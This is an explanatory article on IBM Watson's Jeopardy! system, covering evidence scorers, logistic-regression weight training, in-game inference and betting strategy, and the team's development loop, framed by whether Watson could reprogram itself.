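Watson's developers wrote a rule that, in simplified form, identifies the subject of a verb such as "write" or "publish" as the object's author if the subject can be an author and the object can be a written work. Watson applied this rule to derive a new fact, `authorOf(1,3)`, which it passed to later components. It used a different rule to find the same relation in the phrase "Songs of a Sourdough by Robert W. Service". Watson could then match the two and count the phrase as support for Service, the correct answer.

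This process produced new facts using existing rules. Fodor, Lally and Ferrucci (2008), in *The Prolog Interface to the Unstructured Information Management Architecture*, likewise state that developers write the rules and the program uses them to produce new labels for the text. Lally and Fodor recommend Prolog because it made IBM's developers more productive at writing rules and ran fast enough for a match. They do not describe Watson adding rules. The effort of writing relation rules by hand is further evidence that Watson did not write its own, because IBM would have had less reason to limit itself to common relations if Watson could have written the rest. An undocumented exception is possible, but these papers give no reason to suspect one.

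The new facts belong to the working state, as LUNAR's disposable programs did, though they are a slightly harder case. Prolog treats facts and rules as parts of the same program, so one could argue that every clue added something to Watson's programming. But `authorOf(1,3)` makes sense only while item 1 is "he" and item 3 is "Songs of a Sourdough", and the same numbers would refer to other words in the next clue.

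### What these stages could change

While Watson processed a clue, the stages up to the soft filter wrote only to its working state, which held the grammatical tree, the focus, the answer type, the detected relations, the queries, the retrieved passages and the list of candidates with their filter scores. Watson could also carry over information about the expected answer type from answers already revealed in the same category.

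The same stages used the other four parts without changing them. The code contained the parser and the hand-written rules, and the weights included the soft filter's trained weights. The stored data consisted of the text and databases, and the settings included the number of documents to retrieve.

While IBM was preparing Watson, the software made a lasting change to the stored data. It started from sources that people had chosen, then selected web passages and added them to the collection. This gave Watson more text to search rather than new instructions to follow.

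## How Watson scored answers and learned its weights

After the soft filter, Watson had roughly 100 candidate answers but little evidence about most of them. The rest of the pipeline searched for evidence about each candidate, turned it into numbers and combined the numbers into a confidence. People wrote the software for each step, but training determined how much each number counted, and this is the part of Watson that most resembles self-programming.

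### Searching again for each candidate

Watson's first search used only words from the clue, because it had no candidates yet. It then ran a new search for each candidate, with the candidate as a required term. For *The Sting*, it would look for passages that contained the title and as many of the clue's words as possible, such as "Redford", "Newman" and "grifter". It would do the same for *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid*. A passage about the right film should match more of the clue.

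*Structure Mapping for Jeopardy! Clues* (Murdock, 2011) explains that Watson searched for passages about each candidate answer, wherever the candidate came from. A film title from a database lookup, for example, had no surrounding text, so the search gave the scorers text to analyze. For candidates found in text, Watson also kept the original passages.

Researchers still work on this idea. *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Zhang, Moschitti and Vu, 2025) describes a way to search for text that fits a question and a candidate answer together, and reports that this verifies answers more accurately than standard retrieval.

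### Telling Nixon from Ford

A scorer produces a number for one kind of evidence about a candidate answer. Ferrucci and colleagues reported in 2010 that Watson had more than 50 scorers. Some produced probabilities, others produced counts, and IBM did not require a common scale.

One clue reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned. Suppose that both men are candidates and that Watson has found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Three kinds of scorer would treat it as follows:

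- *Shared words.* This scorer adds up the words that the clue and the passage have in common, counting rare words for more. They share "pardoned" and the date, whichever man is the candidate.
- *Word sequence.* This scorer looks for the longest similar stretch of text. Here that is "on Sept. 8, 1974", which is also the same for both men.
- *Logical form.* This scorer compares who did what to whom. The clue asks for the person who received a pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon.

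The table shows what simplified versions of these scorers might produce. The invented rarity values are 4 for "pardoned", 2 for "1974", and 1 each for the month and the day.

| Scorer | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, by rarity | 8 | 8 |
| Longest similar stretch, in words | 4 | 4 |
| Logical form | 8 | 0 |

Only the logical form distinguishes Nixon from Ford. Even a scorer that compared grammatical subjects would wrongly choose Ford, because "He" is the subject of the clue and "Ford" is the subject of the passage. The logical form records "He" as the object of the pardoning, even though the verb is passive.

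Murdock describes how Watson's logical-form scorer worked. It represented the clue and the passage as two graphs, in which the points were words or names and the lines were relationships between them. It then compared the graphs:

1. Pair the focus of the clue with the candidate in the passage.
2. Follow the lines outward from this pair, and pair other words if they have equivalent meanings and matching relationships.
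3. Never pair one word in the clue with several words in the passage.
4. Add up the rarity values of the clue's paired words.

For Nixon, the search moves from "He" to "pardoned" and then to the date. For Ford, it stops immediately because the line from "pardoned" leads to its object in the clue but to its subject in the passage.

A passage could also earn partial credit. Murdock uses the clue "It's believed Shakespeare wrote part of a 1595 play about this 'Utopia' author" and a made-up passage, "We saw a 16th century play about Thomas More, who wrote Utopia." The scorer could match the date, the play, the book and its author, but not Shakespeare. The passage is still good evidence for Thomas More.

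Like relation detection, the scorer could miss evidence worded in a way nobody had anticipated, even where a simple word count would pick it up. For example, programmers had to add special handling so that "destroy" in a clue could match "destruction" in a passage.

### Dates, places and types

Other scorers used facts about the candidate itself. For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia", Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compared dates could reject Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes, who lived from 1547 to 1616. If a clue asked for an Asian city, a location scorer could favor Beijing over Sydney.

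*Type coercion* was IBM's name for checking whether a candidate was the kind of thing the clue asked for. In the clue about *The Sting*, a component might carry out the check in three steps:

1. Find the database entry for the candidate, here the film rather than the ordinary word "sting".
2. Match the clue's answer type, "flick", to one of the database's own types, such as "film".
3. Check whether the entry has that type, and give the candidate a score.

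Other components used other resources, such as PRISMATIC's counts of how often writers call one thing another. Each could have its own list of types, because Ferrucci and colleagues found that this worked better than making them all share one. The result was only a score, so a candidate of the wrong type could still win if its other evidence was strong enough.

Murdock and Tesauro compare an early version of Watson with and without type coercion. Type coercion made Watson more accurate regardless of how many questions it attempted. The improvement was larger when Watson could skip the 30 percent of questions it was least confident about than when it had to answer them all. Type coercion therefore seems to have helped Watson both choose answers and estimate how likely they were to be correct.

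Most other scorers had less effect on their own. Murdock reports that the logical-form scorer changed the full system's accuracy by less than half a percent. It helped a simple version of Watson less than cruder methods such as counting matching words, but it helped the full system more than they did, presumably because the many other scorers already covered most of what word counting could find. Removing all the scorers that analyzed passages in depth lowered accuracy much more than removing any one of them.

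This overlap made it hard to set the weights by hand, because adding one scorer could change the best weights for many of the others.

### Reducing many scores to one

In *Watson's DeepQA Architecture*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artificial intelligence, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018) estimate that a clue could produce around a million scores. This assumes around 100 candidate answers, 100 pieces of evidence for each candidate and up to 100 scorers for each piece of evidence. The ranking model needed a single value for each feature of a candidate, so Watson had to combine the scores from different passages.

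*A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, by Gondek, Lally and colleagues, describes several ways to combine a candidate answer's scores from different passages. For a strict scorer, such as one that analyzes meaning in depth, keeping the highest score can be enough, because one clear passage may establish the answer. A scorer that only checks whether a candidate appears near words from the clue is less reliable, so agreement between several passages is more informative.

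Adding the scores rewards agreement, but it also lets many weak passages outweigh a few good ones. For many passage scorers, IBM therefore used a *decaying sum*. Watson sorted the scores from highest to lowest, kept the first, halved the second, divided the third by four, and so on:

decaying sum = *p*₀ + *p*₁/2 + *p*₂/4 + *p*₃/8 + …

If a candidate has three passages with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, its decaying sum is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2. Suppose another candidate has seven passages that each score 0.3. Ordinary addition gives 1.8 for the first candidate and 2.1 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The second candidate's decaying sum is only about 0.6, so under that method the candidate with a few good passages ranks higher.

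### Merging equivalent answers

Watson also had to recognize and merge candidates that were the same answer, such as "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy", because each might have different evidence. If a clue asked for a president from Massachusetts, one passage might show that John F. Kennedy was a president and another that Jack Kennedy was from Massachusetts. Merging the two names would combine that evidence under one answer.

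Several components looked for names to merge. One recognized different forms of the same word, and another matched names by pattern, such as a full name with a surname. Others used tables of alternative names that software had extracted from Wikipedia, for example from the links that redirect one title to another.

These components sometimes made mistakes, so it mattered which name Watson kept. If the correct answer was "J.F.K." and Watson merged it with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and kept the airport, it would lose the correct answer. IBM therefore had Watson rank the candidates before merging them and usually keep the higher-ranked name, because the name that fitted the clue was likely to have better evidence.

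Watson could also merge a general answer with a more specific one. In a practice game, contestants had to name what the Lady of the Lake gave to King Arthur. Watson merged "sword" and "Excalibur" and answered "sword", which had ranked higher. When the host asked it to be more specific, it correctly answered "Excalibur".

### From features to a confidence

Watson now had a list of features for each candidate, and a method called *logistic regression* turned them into a confidence. Like the capitals program, it multiplied each feature by its weight and added the results, along with a constant called the intercept:

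*z* = intercept + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here each *x* is a feature and each *w* is its weight. The total, *z*, can be any number, so a second formula converts it into a value between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The constant e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, large positive totals give values close to 1, and large negative totals give values close to 0.

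Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The answer is Argentina, but Bolivia scored higher in simple searches because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. Watson ranked Argentina higher because it had better evidence from geography, supporting passages and reliable sources.

The following example uses three features and invented numbers. The intercept is −2, and the weights are 2.0 for location, 1.5 for passage support and 0.5 for popularity. The two totals are:

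- Argentina: −2 + 2.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25
- Bolivia: −2 + 2.0 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.75

The second formula turns these into confidences of 0.78 and 0.32. The last column of the table shows the results with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0 instead.

| Candidate | Location | Passage support | Popularity | Confidence with weights 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | Confidence with weights 0.2, 0.5, 3.0 |
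|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Bolivia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The new weights make popularity count most, and Bolivia now scores highest. The code and the evidence are the same, so the program has changed only if weights count as code.

A faulty feature can distort the result even when the weights are sensible. Slides from IBM Research include a clue about Louis Pasteur, the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology. Another candidate answer was the film *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*, and one evidence score was 16.2 on a chart that only went up to 1. In the Chile example, a popularity score of 16.2 would add 8.1 to the total and give a confidence above 0.99, even if the other two features were 0. The solution on the slides was to cap the values, a change that engineers make to the software.

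### Comparing candidates and handling gaps

The two confidences in each column of the table add up to more than 1, although only one of the countries can be correct. This is because logistic regression assesses each candidate separately and does not automatically consider the others. Gondek and colleagues point out that this loses useful information. Seeming to be a country is strong evidence for a candidate if no other candidate does, but hardly matters if nearly all of them do.

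Watson therefore also had a *standardized* version of each feature. To calculate it, Watson took the candidate's value, subtracted the average for all the candidates for that clue, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Suppose a type score is either 1 or 0 and there are five candidates. If only one scores 1, the average is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and that candidate's standardized score is (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2. If four score 1, the average is 0.8, the standard deviation is still 0.4, and each of the four gets only (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5.

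Many features had no value for some candidates. A scorer that compares dates can't score a candidate if the clue doesn't mention a date, and a database can't be used to check the type of something it doesn't contain. Treating such a gap as 0 would confuse "no evidence" with "bad evidence". IBM used several rules for filling the gaps, and could add a feature that recorded whether a value was missing. Training could then give that feature its own weight.

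### What training did

To set the weights, IBM ran Watson on about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions. Gondek and colleagues report that this produced 5.7 million question-answer pairs, or about 228 candidates per question, and that each pair had 550 features. Every pair was labeled correct or incorrect using an answer key made by people.

Training adjusted the weights so that Watson's confidences fitted these labels as closely as possible. In the Chile example, the key would label Argentina correct and Bolivia incorrect. The first set of weights gives a probability of 0.78 that Argentina is correct and 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 that Bolivia is incorrect. A standard measure of fit is the product of these probabilities, which is about 0.53. The second set gives 0.52 and 0.28, whose product is about 0.15, so the first set fits this clue better. In practice, training had to find weights that worked well across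 all the pairs. It also used regularization, which discourages extreme weights that might fit the training questions only by chance.

In the main stages of ranking, Watson had about 94 incorrect question-answer pairs for every correct one. A model that rejected every candidate answer would therefore have been right about 99 percent of the time but useless in a game. IBM tried several remedies and settled on counting each incorrect pair half as much as a correct one.

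Watson learned from labels that marked answers as correct or incorrect, not from explanations of why an answer was correct. If popular candidate answers had usually been correct in the training questions, popularity would have tended to get a higher weight, whether or not it was a good reason to believe an answer.

### Seven phases of ranking

Watson did not rank the candidates only once. It had seven phases, which reused the same basic method on different candidates or different combinations of evidence:

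1. *Hitlist normalization* ranked all the candidates and kept the top 100. Candidates that had failed the soft filter rejoined the others here.
2. *Base* ranked the remaining candidates again, with their standardized features recalculated.
3. *Transfer learning* adjusted the ranking for rare kinds of question.
4. *Answer merging* combined equivalent candidates and ranked the results.
5. *Elite* ranked only the top five, using weights from training on top-five candidates.
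6. *Evidence diffusion* let a candidate use evidence from a related one.
7. *Multi-answers* combined candidates when a clue asked for more than one answer, such as two countries.

Discarding poor candidates made the later comparisons more useful. The elite phase, which compared the remaining candidates, needed its own weights because a feature that separates good answers from poor ones may do little to separate the best answer from the second best.

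Watson also used different weights for different classes of question. Puzzles, multiple-choice questions, dates and numbers each had their own set. Clues with no focus and clues with no answer type also had their own sets, because some scorers did not work well on them. All other questions shared a default set.

Final Jeopardy clues differ from ordinary clues in topic and complexity, but there were too few of them to train a good model from scratch. The transfer-learning phase therefore used the confidence from the base phase as one of its features. Training on Final Jeopardy clues could then determine how much weight to give that confidence and how much to correct it.

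Watson used evidence diffusion to handle cases where the best evidence supported the wrong candidate. The answer to one clue is the country you can visit by flying into Sunan International Airport. The airport is in Pyongyang, and most texts mention the city rather than the country, so Watson could rank Pyongyang above the correct answer, North Korea. Because the clue called for a country and Pyongyang is in North Korea, Watson could give North Korea the city's scores as extra features. Training determined how much weight those features had.

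This could go wrong if the relationship did not matter to the question. For example, Japan once ruled Pyongyang, but that does not justify transferring the city's evidence about an airport to Japan. Because Watson could not determine which relationships were relevant to a given clue, IBM gave it a fixed list of common ones and allowed the transfer only if the original candidate was of the wrong type.

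IBM's software also trained the phases in order. It trained the weights for one phase and applied them to the training questions, and the next phase could then use the resulting ranks and confidences as features.

### How much the framework helped

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of accurate confidence estimates with two imaginary systems that can each answer 40 of every 100 questions correctly. If each attempts only the 50 questions it is most confident about, the system with perfect estimates will include all 40 it can answer and get 80 percent of its attempts right. The system whose estimates are unrelated to whether its answers are right will get only 40 percent right.

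Gondek and colleagues compared the full framework with a single round of logistic regression. The full framework raised accuracy, the share of all questions that Watson answered correctly, by 4.5 percentage points. It also raised precision on the 70 percent of questions with the highest confidence by 5.9 points.

The researchers also added the improvements one at a time. Standardizing the features produced a small gain that was not statistically significant. Better treatment of missing values added 2.4 points of accuracy, and the remaining phases, together with separate weights for different kinds of question, added another 1.6. The treatment of missing values therefore helped more than the additional phases, although the phases might have shown a larger gain if they had been added first.

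### What people fixed and what training could set

Training set the weights and intercepts for each phase and class of question, and helped set the soft filter's cut-off. For rare classes of question, software also chose which features to use, because a model with 550 features and few examples can easily learn accidental patterns. The target was about one feature for every ten training questions. The researchers had first selected these features by hand, which they found laborious and arbitrary.

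People decided almost everything else. They wrote the scorers, arranged the phases, identified the classes of question that needed their own weights, and chose how to combine scores from different passages. They also chose logistic regression, which consistently worked better than the other learning methods they tried, including neural networks and decision trees.

Some of these decisions could have been automated. Gondek and colleagues mention, for example, that software could have discovered the classes of question, but people identified them for the version that played on television.

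Training was limited in the same way as in the spam filter. It could make the date scorer decisive, or reduce its weight to zero, which had the same effect as removing it. But if nobody had written the scorer, no choice of weights would have made Watson compare Thoreau's date of birth with the year in the clue.

This training was not self-modification by the strict definition, because it made lasting changes to Watson's weights but not to its instructions, and IBM's researchers started it. IBM could retrain the weights for another kind of question, as it did when adapting Watson to TREC.

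### Was Watson a meta-learning system?

Watson learned how to combine the results of other programs, some of which had also learned from data. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu consider whether this makes it a *meta-learning* system, one that learned how to learn, but they hesitate to call it that.

They distinguish two levels of learning. In ordinary learning, which they call base-learning, an algorithm with fixed settings θ uses data to select the parameters μ of a function. In meta-learning, the system also uses its experience of learning to choose θ. For the spam filter that retrains every night, μ would be the word weights and θ would include the step size. The filter would be doing meta-learning if it used the results of earlier training to choose a better step size.

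Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hesitate to call this meta-learning because, as they understand it, meta-learning requires the underlying components to be machine-learning systems. Some of Watson's scorers could instead be rules that a programmer had written, and the ranking model treated their scores like any others. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conclude that IBM built a system that learned which modules work best for a given question, candidate answer and body of evidence.

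Ferrucci and colleagues call part of Watson a "metalearner", by which they mean a model that takes the outputs of other trained models as its inputs. Such a model can learn to give one component more weight than another without changing how it or any of the components learns.

The definition with θ and μ gives a stronger reason not to call Watson a meta-learning system. The weights in its logistic regression correspond to μ. The choice of logistic regression and the half weight for incorrect answers belong to θ, and the researchers settled both by experiment. The automatic choice of features for rare questions is a borderline case. It determined which features the learning rule could use, but it followed a procedure that people had chosen and that training did not revise.

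## What changed inside Watson during a match

IBM's researchers finished training Watson's weights before the match, but Watson still adjusted its answers and strategy as each game went on. According to the science writer Juli Berwald, IBM said it had made no changes to Watson since a practice round on January 13, the day before the match. If so, any changes during play came from Watson's own operation.

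Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that Watson could not see or hear. It received the text of each clue electronically when the clue appeared on the board, and a separate signal when the buzzer opened. To buzz in, it used a mechanical thumb to press the same kind of button that Jennings and Rutter used. Watson also received the scores and the correct answers to the clues already played.

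### Learning from revealed answers

Watson used the correct answers to earlier clues in a category to infer what the remaining answers might have in common. *Special Questions and techniques*, by Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll, describes how it did this for *lexical constraints*, which are requirements on an answer's spelling, length or sound. About 13 percent of clues have such a constraint. In "10-Letter 'W'ords", for example, every answer has ten letters and begins with W.

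IBM's programmers wrote code for a few dozen kinds of constraint. Watson usually recognized a constraint from the title of the category, but some titles were too playful. "Whirled Capitals", for instance, could mean anagrams of world capitals, and a system that missed the hint might lose all five clues. Revealed answers gave Watson a second chance:

1. After each clue, compare the correct answers revealed so far in the category with every kind of constraint.
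2. Keep any constraint that fits all of them.
3. Estimate the probability that the category really has this constraint, using about 75,000 past answers to judge how often an answer would fit by chance.
4. If the probability is above 96 percent, apply the constraint to the rest of the category.
5. Drop the constraint if a later answer breaks it.

The following simplified calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that one category in 1,000 requires answers beginning with W, and that 3 percent of answers in other categories begin with W anyway. After three revealed answers that all begin with W, the probability that the category requires it is:

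0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.03³) ≈ 0.97

The probability would be about 3 percent after one such answer and about 53 percent after two, so Watson would start applying the constraint after the third. In one real category during development, Watson needed three revealed answers to infer that every answer contained four I's. In another, it needed two to infer that the answers were anagrams.

When a constraint was active, each candidate answer to the next clue received a feature recording whether it met the constraint. The ranking model combined this feature with the other evidence, using the weights from training. A word that had looked like a good answer could now rank below one with the right letters, even though the weights had not changed.

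Prager and colleagues tested the method on 122 categories with a lexical constraint. For the last clue in each, they took the correct answer and made up a wrong one that was the right type but broke the constraint. When Watson also used what it had inferred from the four earlier answers, it rejected 16 wrong answers that it had accepted using the category title alone, but it also rejected one correct answer. Because the wrong answers were made up, the result does not show how many more clues Watson would have answered correctly in a game.

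Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson's accuracy rose by about 4 percent from the first clue in a category to the last when it could learn from revealed answers. Watson used those answers to work out both lexical constraints and the type of thing a category was asking for.

### Practicing against simulated opponents

Besides answering clues, Watson had to choose clues and decide when to buzz and how much to bet. A separate set of programs made these decisions. Tesauro and colleagues developed the programs using a simulator of *Jeopardy!* games.

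The simulator used random draws instead of actual clues and answers to determine who buzzed, who was right and how much each player bet, with probabilities based on about 3,000 past episodes. It had three models of human opponents, for average contestants, champions and the very best players. The average contestant got 64 percent of Daily Doubles right, for example, while the model based on the ten best players got 80.5 percent.

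Tesauro and colleagues used millions of simulated games to train a neural network that estimated Watson's chance of winning from any position. Its inputs included the three scores and how much of the game remained. If *V* is this estimate and *p* is the probability of answering a Daily Double correctly, the value of a bet is:

value = *p* × *V*(score + bet) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(score − bet)

Their analysis of a bet by a human contestant shows how this works. The player had $10,400, and the opponents had $11,400 and $9,400. After a $1,000 bet, the player's chance of winning would be 39 percent with a right answer and 31 percent with a wrong one. After a bet of the full $10,400, it would be 70 percent or 3 percent. A player with a 70 percent chance of answering correctly should bet everything, for a 49.9 percent chance of winning, compared with 36.6 percent for the small bet. If the chance of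 answering correctly were only 40 percent, the small bet would be better by the same formula, with a 34 percent chance of winning compared with 30 percent for the full bet.

Watson updated its estimate of *p* during play, based on how many earlier clues in the category it had got right and wrong. In one practice game it had answered four out of four correctly, which raised the estimate to its maximum of 75 percent. With that estimate, the formula gave a bet of about $9,300, but Watson bet $6,700 because the researchers had added limits on risk.

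People chose those limits. Ferrucci (2011), in *Smartest Machine*, recalls that Watson bet huge amounts in some practice games because doing so won most often over many games. He disliked how much it could lose in any one game, so he had the strategy team adjust its betting.

### Calculations during the game

Near the end of a game, the neural network's estimates could be badly wrong, so Watson instead used *Monte Carlo* calculations, which simulate the rest of the game many times with random draws and count how often each choice leads to a win. For Final Jeopardy, Watson drew about 10,000 sets of possible bets by its opponents and compared every legal bet of its own.

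Watson used a similar method to decide whether to buzz on the last five clues before Final Jeopardy. For most of the game, it buzzed if its confidence was above about 50 percent, but this threshold could change sharply at the end. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its nearest opponent had $13,500, with one $800 clue left. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice the next score cannot lose with sensible betting. The opponent could keep Watson from such a lead only by answering the last clue correctly, whether Watson stayed silent or buzzed, answered wrong, and fell to $27,200. Watson had nothing to lose by guessing, so the threshold fell to zero.

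Watson also recalculated where the Daily Doubles were likely to be. They tend to be in the lower rows and are most common in the first column. Watson started with these historical frequencies and updated them with Bayes' rule as the players uncovered squares. If *p*(*i*) is the probability that square *i* hides the only Daily Double, and square *j* turns out to be an ordinary clue, the new probability for *i* is:

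new *p*(*i*) = *p*(*i*) / (1 − *p*(*j*))

Suppose four squares remain, and their probabilities of hiding the Daily Double are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Watson picks the most likely one and finds an ordinary clue. It then divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.6, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The second round has two Daily Doubles, which are never in the same column, so when Watson finds one, it sets the probability for the rest of that column to zero.

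Once the players had found all the Daily Doubles, Watson chose the lowest-value clue in the category where it could learn most from the revealed answers, to prepare for the higher-value ones. Strong human players could counter this by starting with the high-value clues at the bottom of such a category, and Tesauro and colleagues saw some evidence that Jennings and Rutter did so. Tesauro and colleagues do not describe Watson revising its model of its opponents to fit how they were playing.

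### How much strategy helped

In simulations, Watson won 50 percent of games with simple strategies and 70 percent with advanced ones. Against the strongest simulated players, it won 62.1 percent of two-game matches when it chose clues from left to right and top to bottom, and 70.9 percent when it used Bayes' rule to look for Daily Doubles. Choosing clues for what it could learn from them added only 0.3 percentage points.

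The simulator had also helped to tune the advanced strategies, so it might have overestimated their benefit. It predicted that Watson would win 72.4 percent of its 55 practice games against former champions, and Watson won 70.9 percent. That result supports the simulator's estimate of the overall win rate but not of the 20-point gain, because Watson used its advanced strategies in all of those games.

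### Repeating Jennings's mistake

In the first game, one clue asked for the decade in which Oreo cookies were introduced. Jennings wrongly answered the 1920s. Watson then buzzed in and gave the same answer, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*.

Watson never received the words of Jennings's answer, so it could not use them. Steve Canepa, an IBM manager, told the Los Angeles Times (*IBM's Watson on Jeopardy*, 2011) that Watson took its input only from the question board and that hearing the other players might be a future feature. IBM had considered speech recognition and trained it on the host's voice. Ferrucci says the team left it out because errors in hearing would have made it harder to tell how well Watson answered questions. Chris Welty, another member of the team, said in CultureMap Houston's *What Is Banter?* that they ignored opponents'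 wrong answers because "we just didn't think it would ever happen."

The same assumption appears in the simulator. When one simulated human player gets a clue wrong, the other human becomes more likely to get it wrong too, but there is no such link between Watson and either human. Watson's strategy programs distinguished a first attempt at a clue from an attempt after someone else had failed, but a human's mistake did not lower Watson's confidence in its own answer.

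Watson could not have corrected this itself. It could easily have removed "1920s" from its list of candidates and moved to the next one, but only if people had supplied it with Jennings's answer and instructions for using it. Learning from revealed answers could not have helped either, because the show reveals the correct answer only after the players have finished with the clue.

### "Toronto" in "U.S. Cities"

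The first game's Final Jeopardy clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson gave Toronto a confidence of 14 percent and Chicago, the correct answer, 11 percent. On an ordinary clue, it would not have buzzed in, but Final Jeopardy required an answer, so it displayed "Toronto" followed by a row of question marks.

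Watson treated the category as only weak evidence. Ferrucci explains that the answers in a category about cities are often not cities. One earlier clue in a "U.S. Cities" category asked what waterway helped Rochester, New York, to grow, and the answer was the Erie Canal. A rule that accepted only American cities would have rejected it. Watson found more evidence connecting Toronto with World War II, because of the city's Lester Pearson airport. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* reports that the several places in the United States called Toronto may also have caused confusion.

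When the clue instead began with "This U.S. City", Watson ranked Chicago first, so it already had enough information to prefer Chicago. The wording changed the result because Watson's weights gave more importance to a type stated in the clue than to one in the category title.

Watson could not have changed those weights during the match. It also could not learn from earlier answers in the category, because Final Jeopardy has only one clue. After the show revealed that the answer was Chicago, retraining on this clue might have given the category title more weight, but the researchers would have had to start the retraining. Retraining might also have made Watson worse at clues like the one about Rochester.

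Watson's betting program allowed for the possibility of a mistake. Before seeing a Final Jeopardy clue, Watson used the category title and its results on thousands of past categories to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Tesauro and colleagues list "U.S. Cities" among the categories where this estimate was unusually low. A small bet also made sense because Watson was far ahead, with $36,681 to Rutter's $5,400 and Jennings's $2,400 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, and had a second game to play.

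### Applying the five questions

The table applies the five questions to what changed during play.

| What changed | What started the change? | How long did it last? | Instructions or values? | Could it alter the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints and answer types inferred from revealed answers | Watson | At most the rest of the category | Values | No |
| Estimated chance of answering a Daily Double | Watson | The rest of the category | Values | No |
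| Daily Double probabilities | Watson, after each uncovered square | The rest of the round | Values | No |
| Bets and endgame buzz thresholds | Watson | One decision | Values | No |
| Scores and record of clues played | The players and the host | The game, with first-game scores kept for the second | Values | No |

Inferred constraints come closest to self-modification. "Every answer must contain four I's" looks like a new rule, and Watson began to apply it without being told to. If each clue is a separate task, the rule also outlasted the task that produced it. But the code for checking letters already existed, so a programmer could have produced the same result by entering only the letter I and the number 4. If nobody had written code to recognize palindromes, Watson could have processed four palindromic answers in a row without inferring that the fifth would be one too.

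Watson could influence some of what it learned during a match by choosing clues. The researchers had decided when it should look for informative clues, and they had set the 96 percent threshold for accepting a constraint. What Watson learned could change which constraints it applied, but not that threshold or the kinds of constraint it could consider.

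## Who changed Watson's program between versions

Between matches, IBM's team could change anything that Watson could not change itself during a match. Ferrucci and colleagues chart seven versions of Watson from December 2007 to April 2010. It improved greatly in that time, and the project's records show which improvements came from people and which came from software.

### The systems IBM started with

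Four people had spent six years developing PIQUANT, which got only 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. Its confidence estimates were also poor. It got only 47 percent right even on the 5 percent of clues it was most confident about.

IBM also tried OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenEphyra could answer 45 percent of the questions from the 2002 TREC contest when it searched the live web, but fewer than 15 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues. IBM put little work into adapting either system, and Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would have helped both. The scores therefore show how far the systems were from champion level before such tuning.

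The researchers then spent many months adding published algorithms to a standard pipeline, with little effect on either *Jeopardy!* or TREC questions. They eventually replaced nearly everything, including how they worked, and moved from private offices to a shared "war room". By the end of 2007 they had a new framework, DeepQA. Its first version answered poorly, but any researcher could plug in a component and measure its effect on the whole system.

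### The development loop

Ferrucci and Brown (2012), in *AdaptWatson*, describe the procedure that the team followed from then on:

1. Systems engineers combine the latest version of every component and compile the system.
2. They run the training software, which sets the weights again.
3. They run the system on test questions that played no part in training. Researchers study the results for some of these, the development questions. The others are *blind* questions, which the team has not seen.
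4. Experts in the subject check the answer key against the system's answers.
5. Researchers sort the wrong answers into classes, such as failed searches or mistakes about the answer type.
6. They estimate how much accuracy would rise if they solved a whole class. They call this the *headroom*.
7. If the headroom is large enough, they look for new sources, write a new component or revise an old one.
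8. If the component improves the results, it joins the next version. If not, they rework it or shelve the idea.

The loop then starts again, until the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

Suppose Watson gets 700 of 2,000 development questions wrong. In 90 of those cases, a famous name in the clue dominated the search results, as Mario Batali's did. Another 6 are anagrams of rivers. Solving the search problem would raise accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points (90 / 2,000), while solving the anagrams would add at most 0.3. A real solution seldom fixes every case in a class, but the researchers can use these estimates to decide which problems to work on. The team tried to avoid fixing very narrow problems, which Ferrucci and Brown call "mole whacking".

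The experts' check matters because Watson sometimes found a correct answer that the key did not list. For example, if the key listed only "light" for the clue about phosphors, "photons" would count as wrong.

Blind questions, which nobody has looked at, are needed to show whether a change helps overall or only with the examples the researchers have studied. For example, a researcher who saw Watson give cytoplasm a low score because its sources call it a fluid could write a rule that treats every fluid as a liquid. That would fix the question about cell division, but physicists also call air a fluid, so the rule might cause new mistakes on other questions.

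### How much work and how much progress

The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, or about five a day. Each took about 2,000 hours of processor time on average and produced more than 10 gigabytes of data for analyzing errors. Gondek and colleagues later reported more than 7,000 experiments.

| System | Share of clues attempted | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT baseline | 100% | 13% |
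| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |

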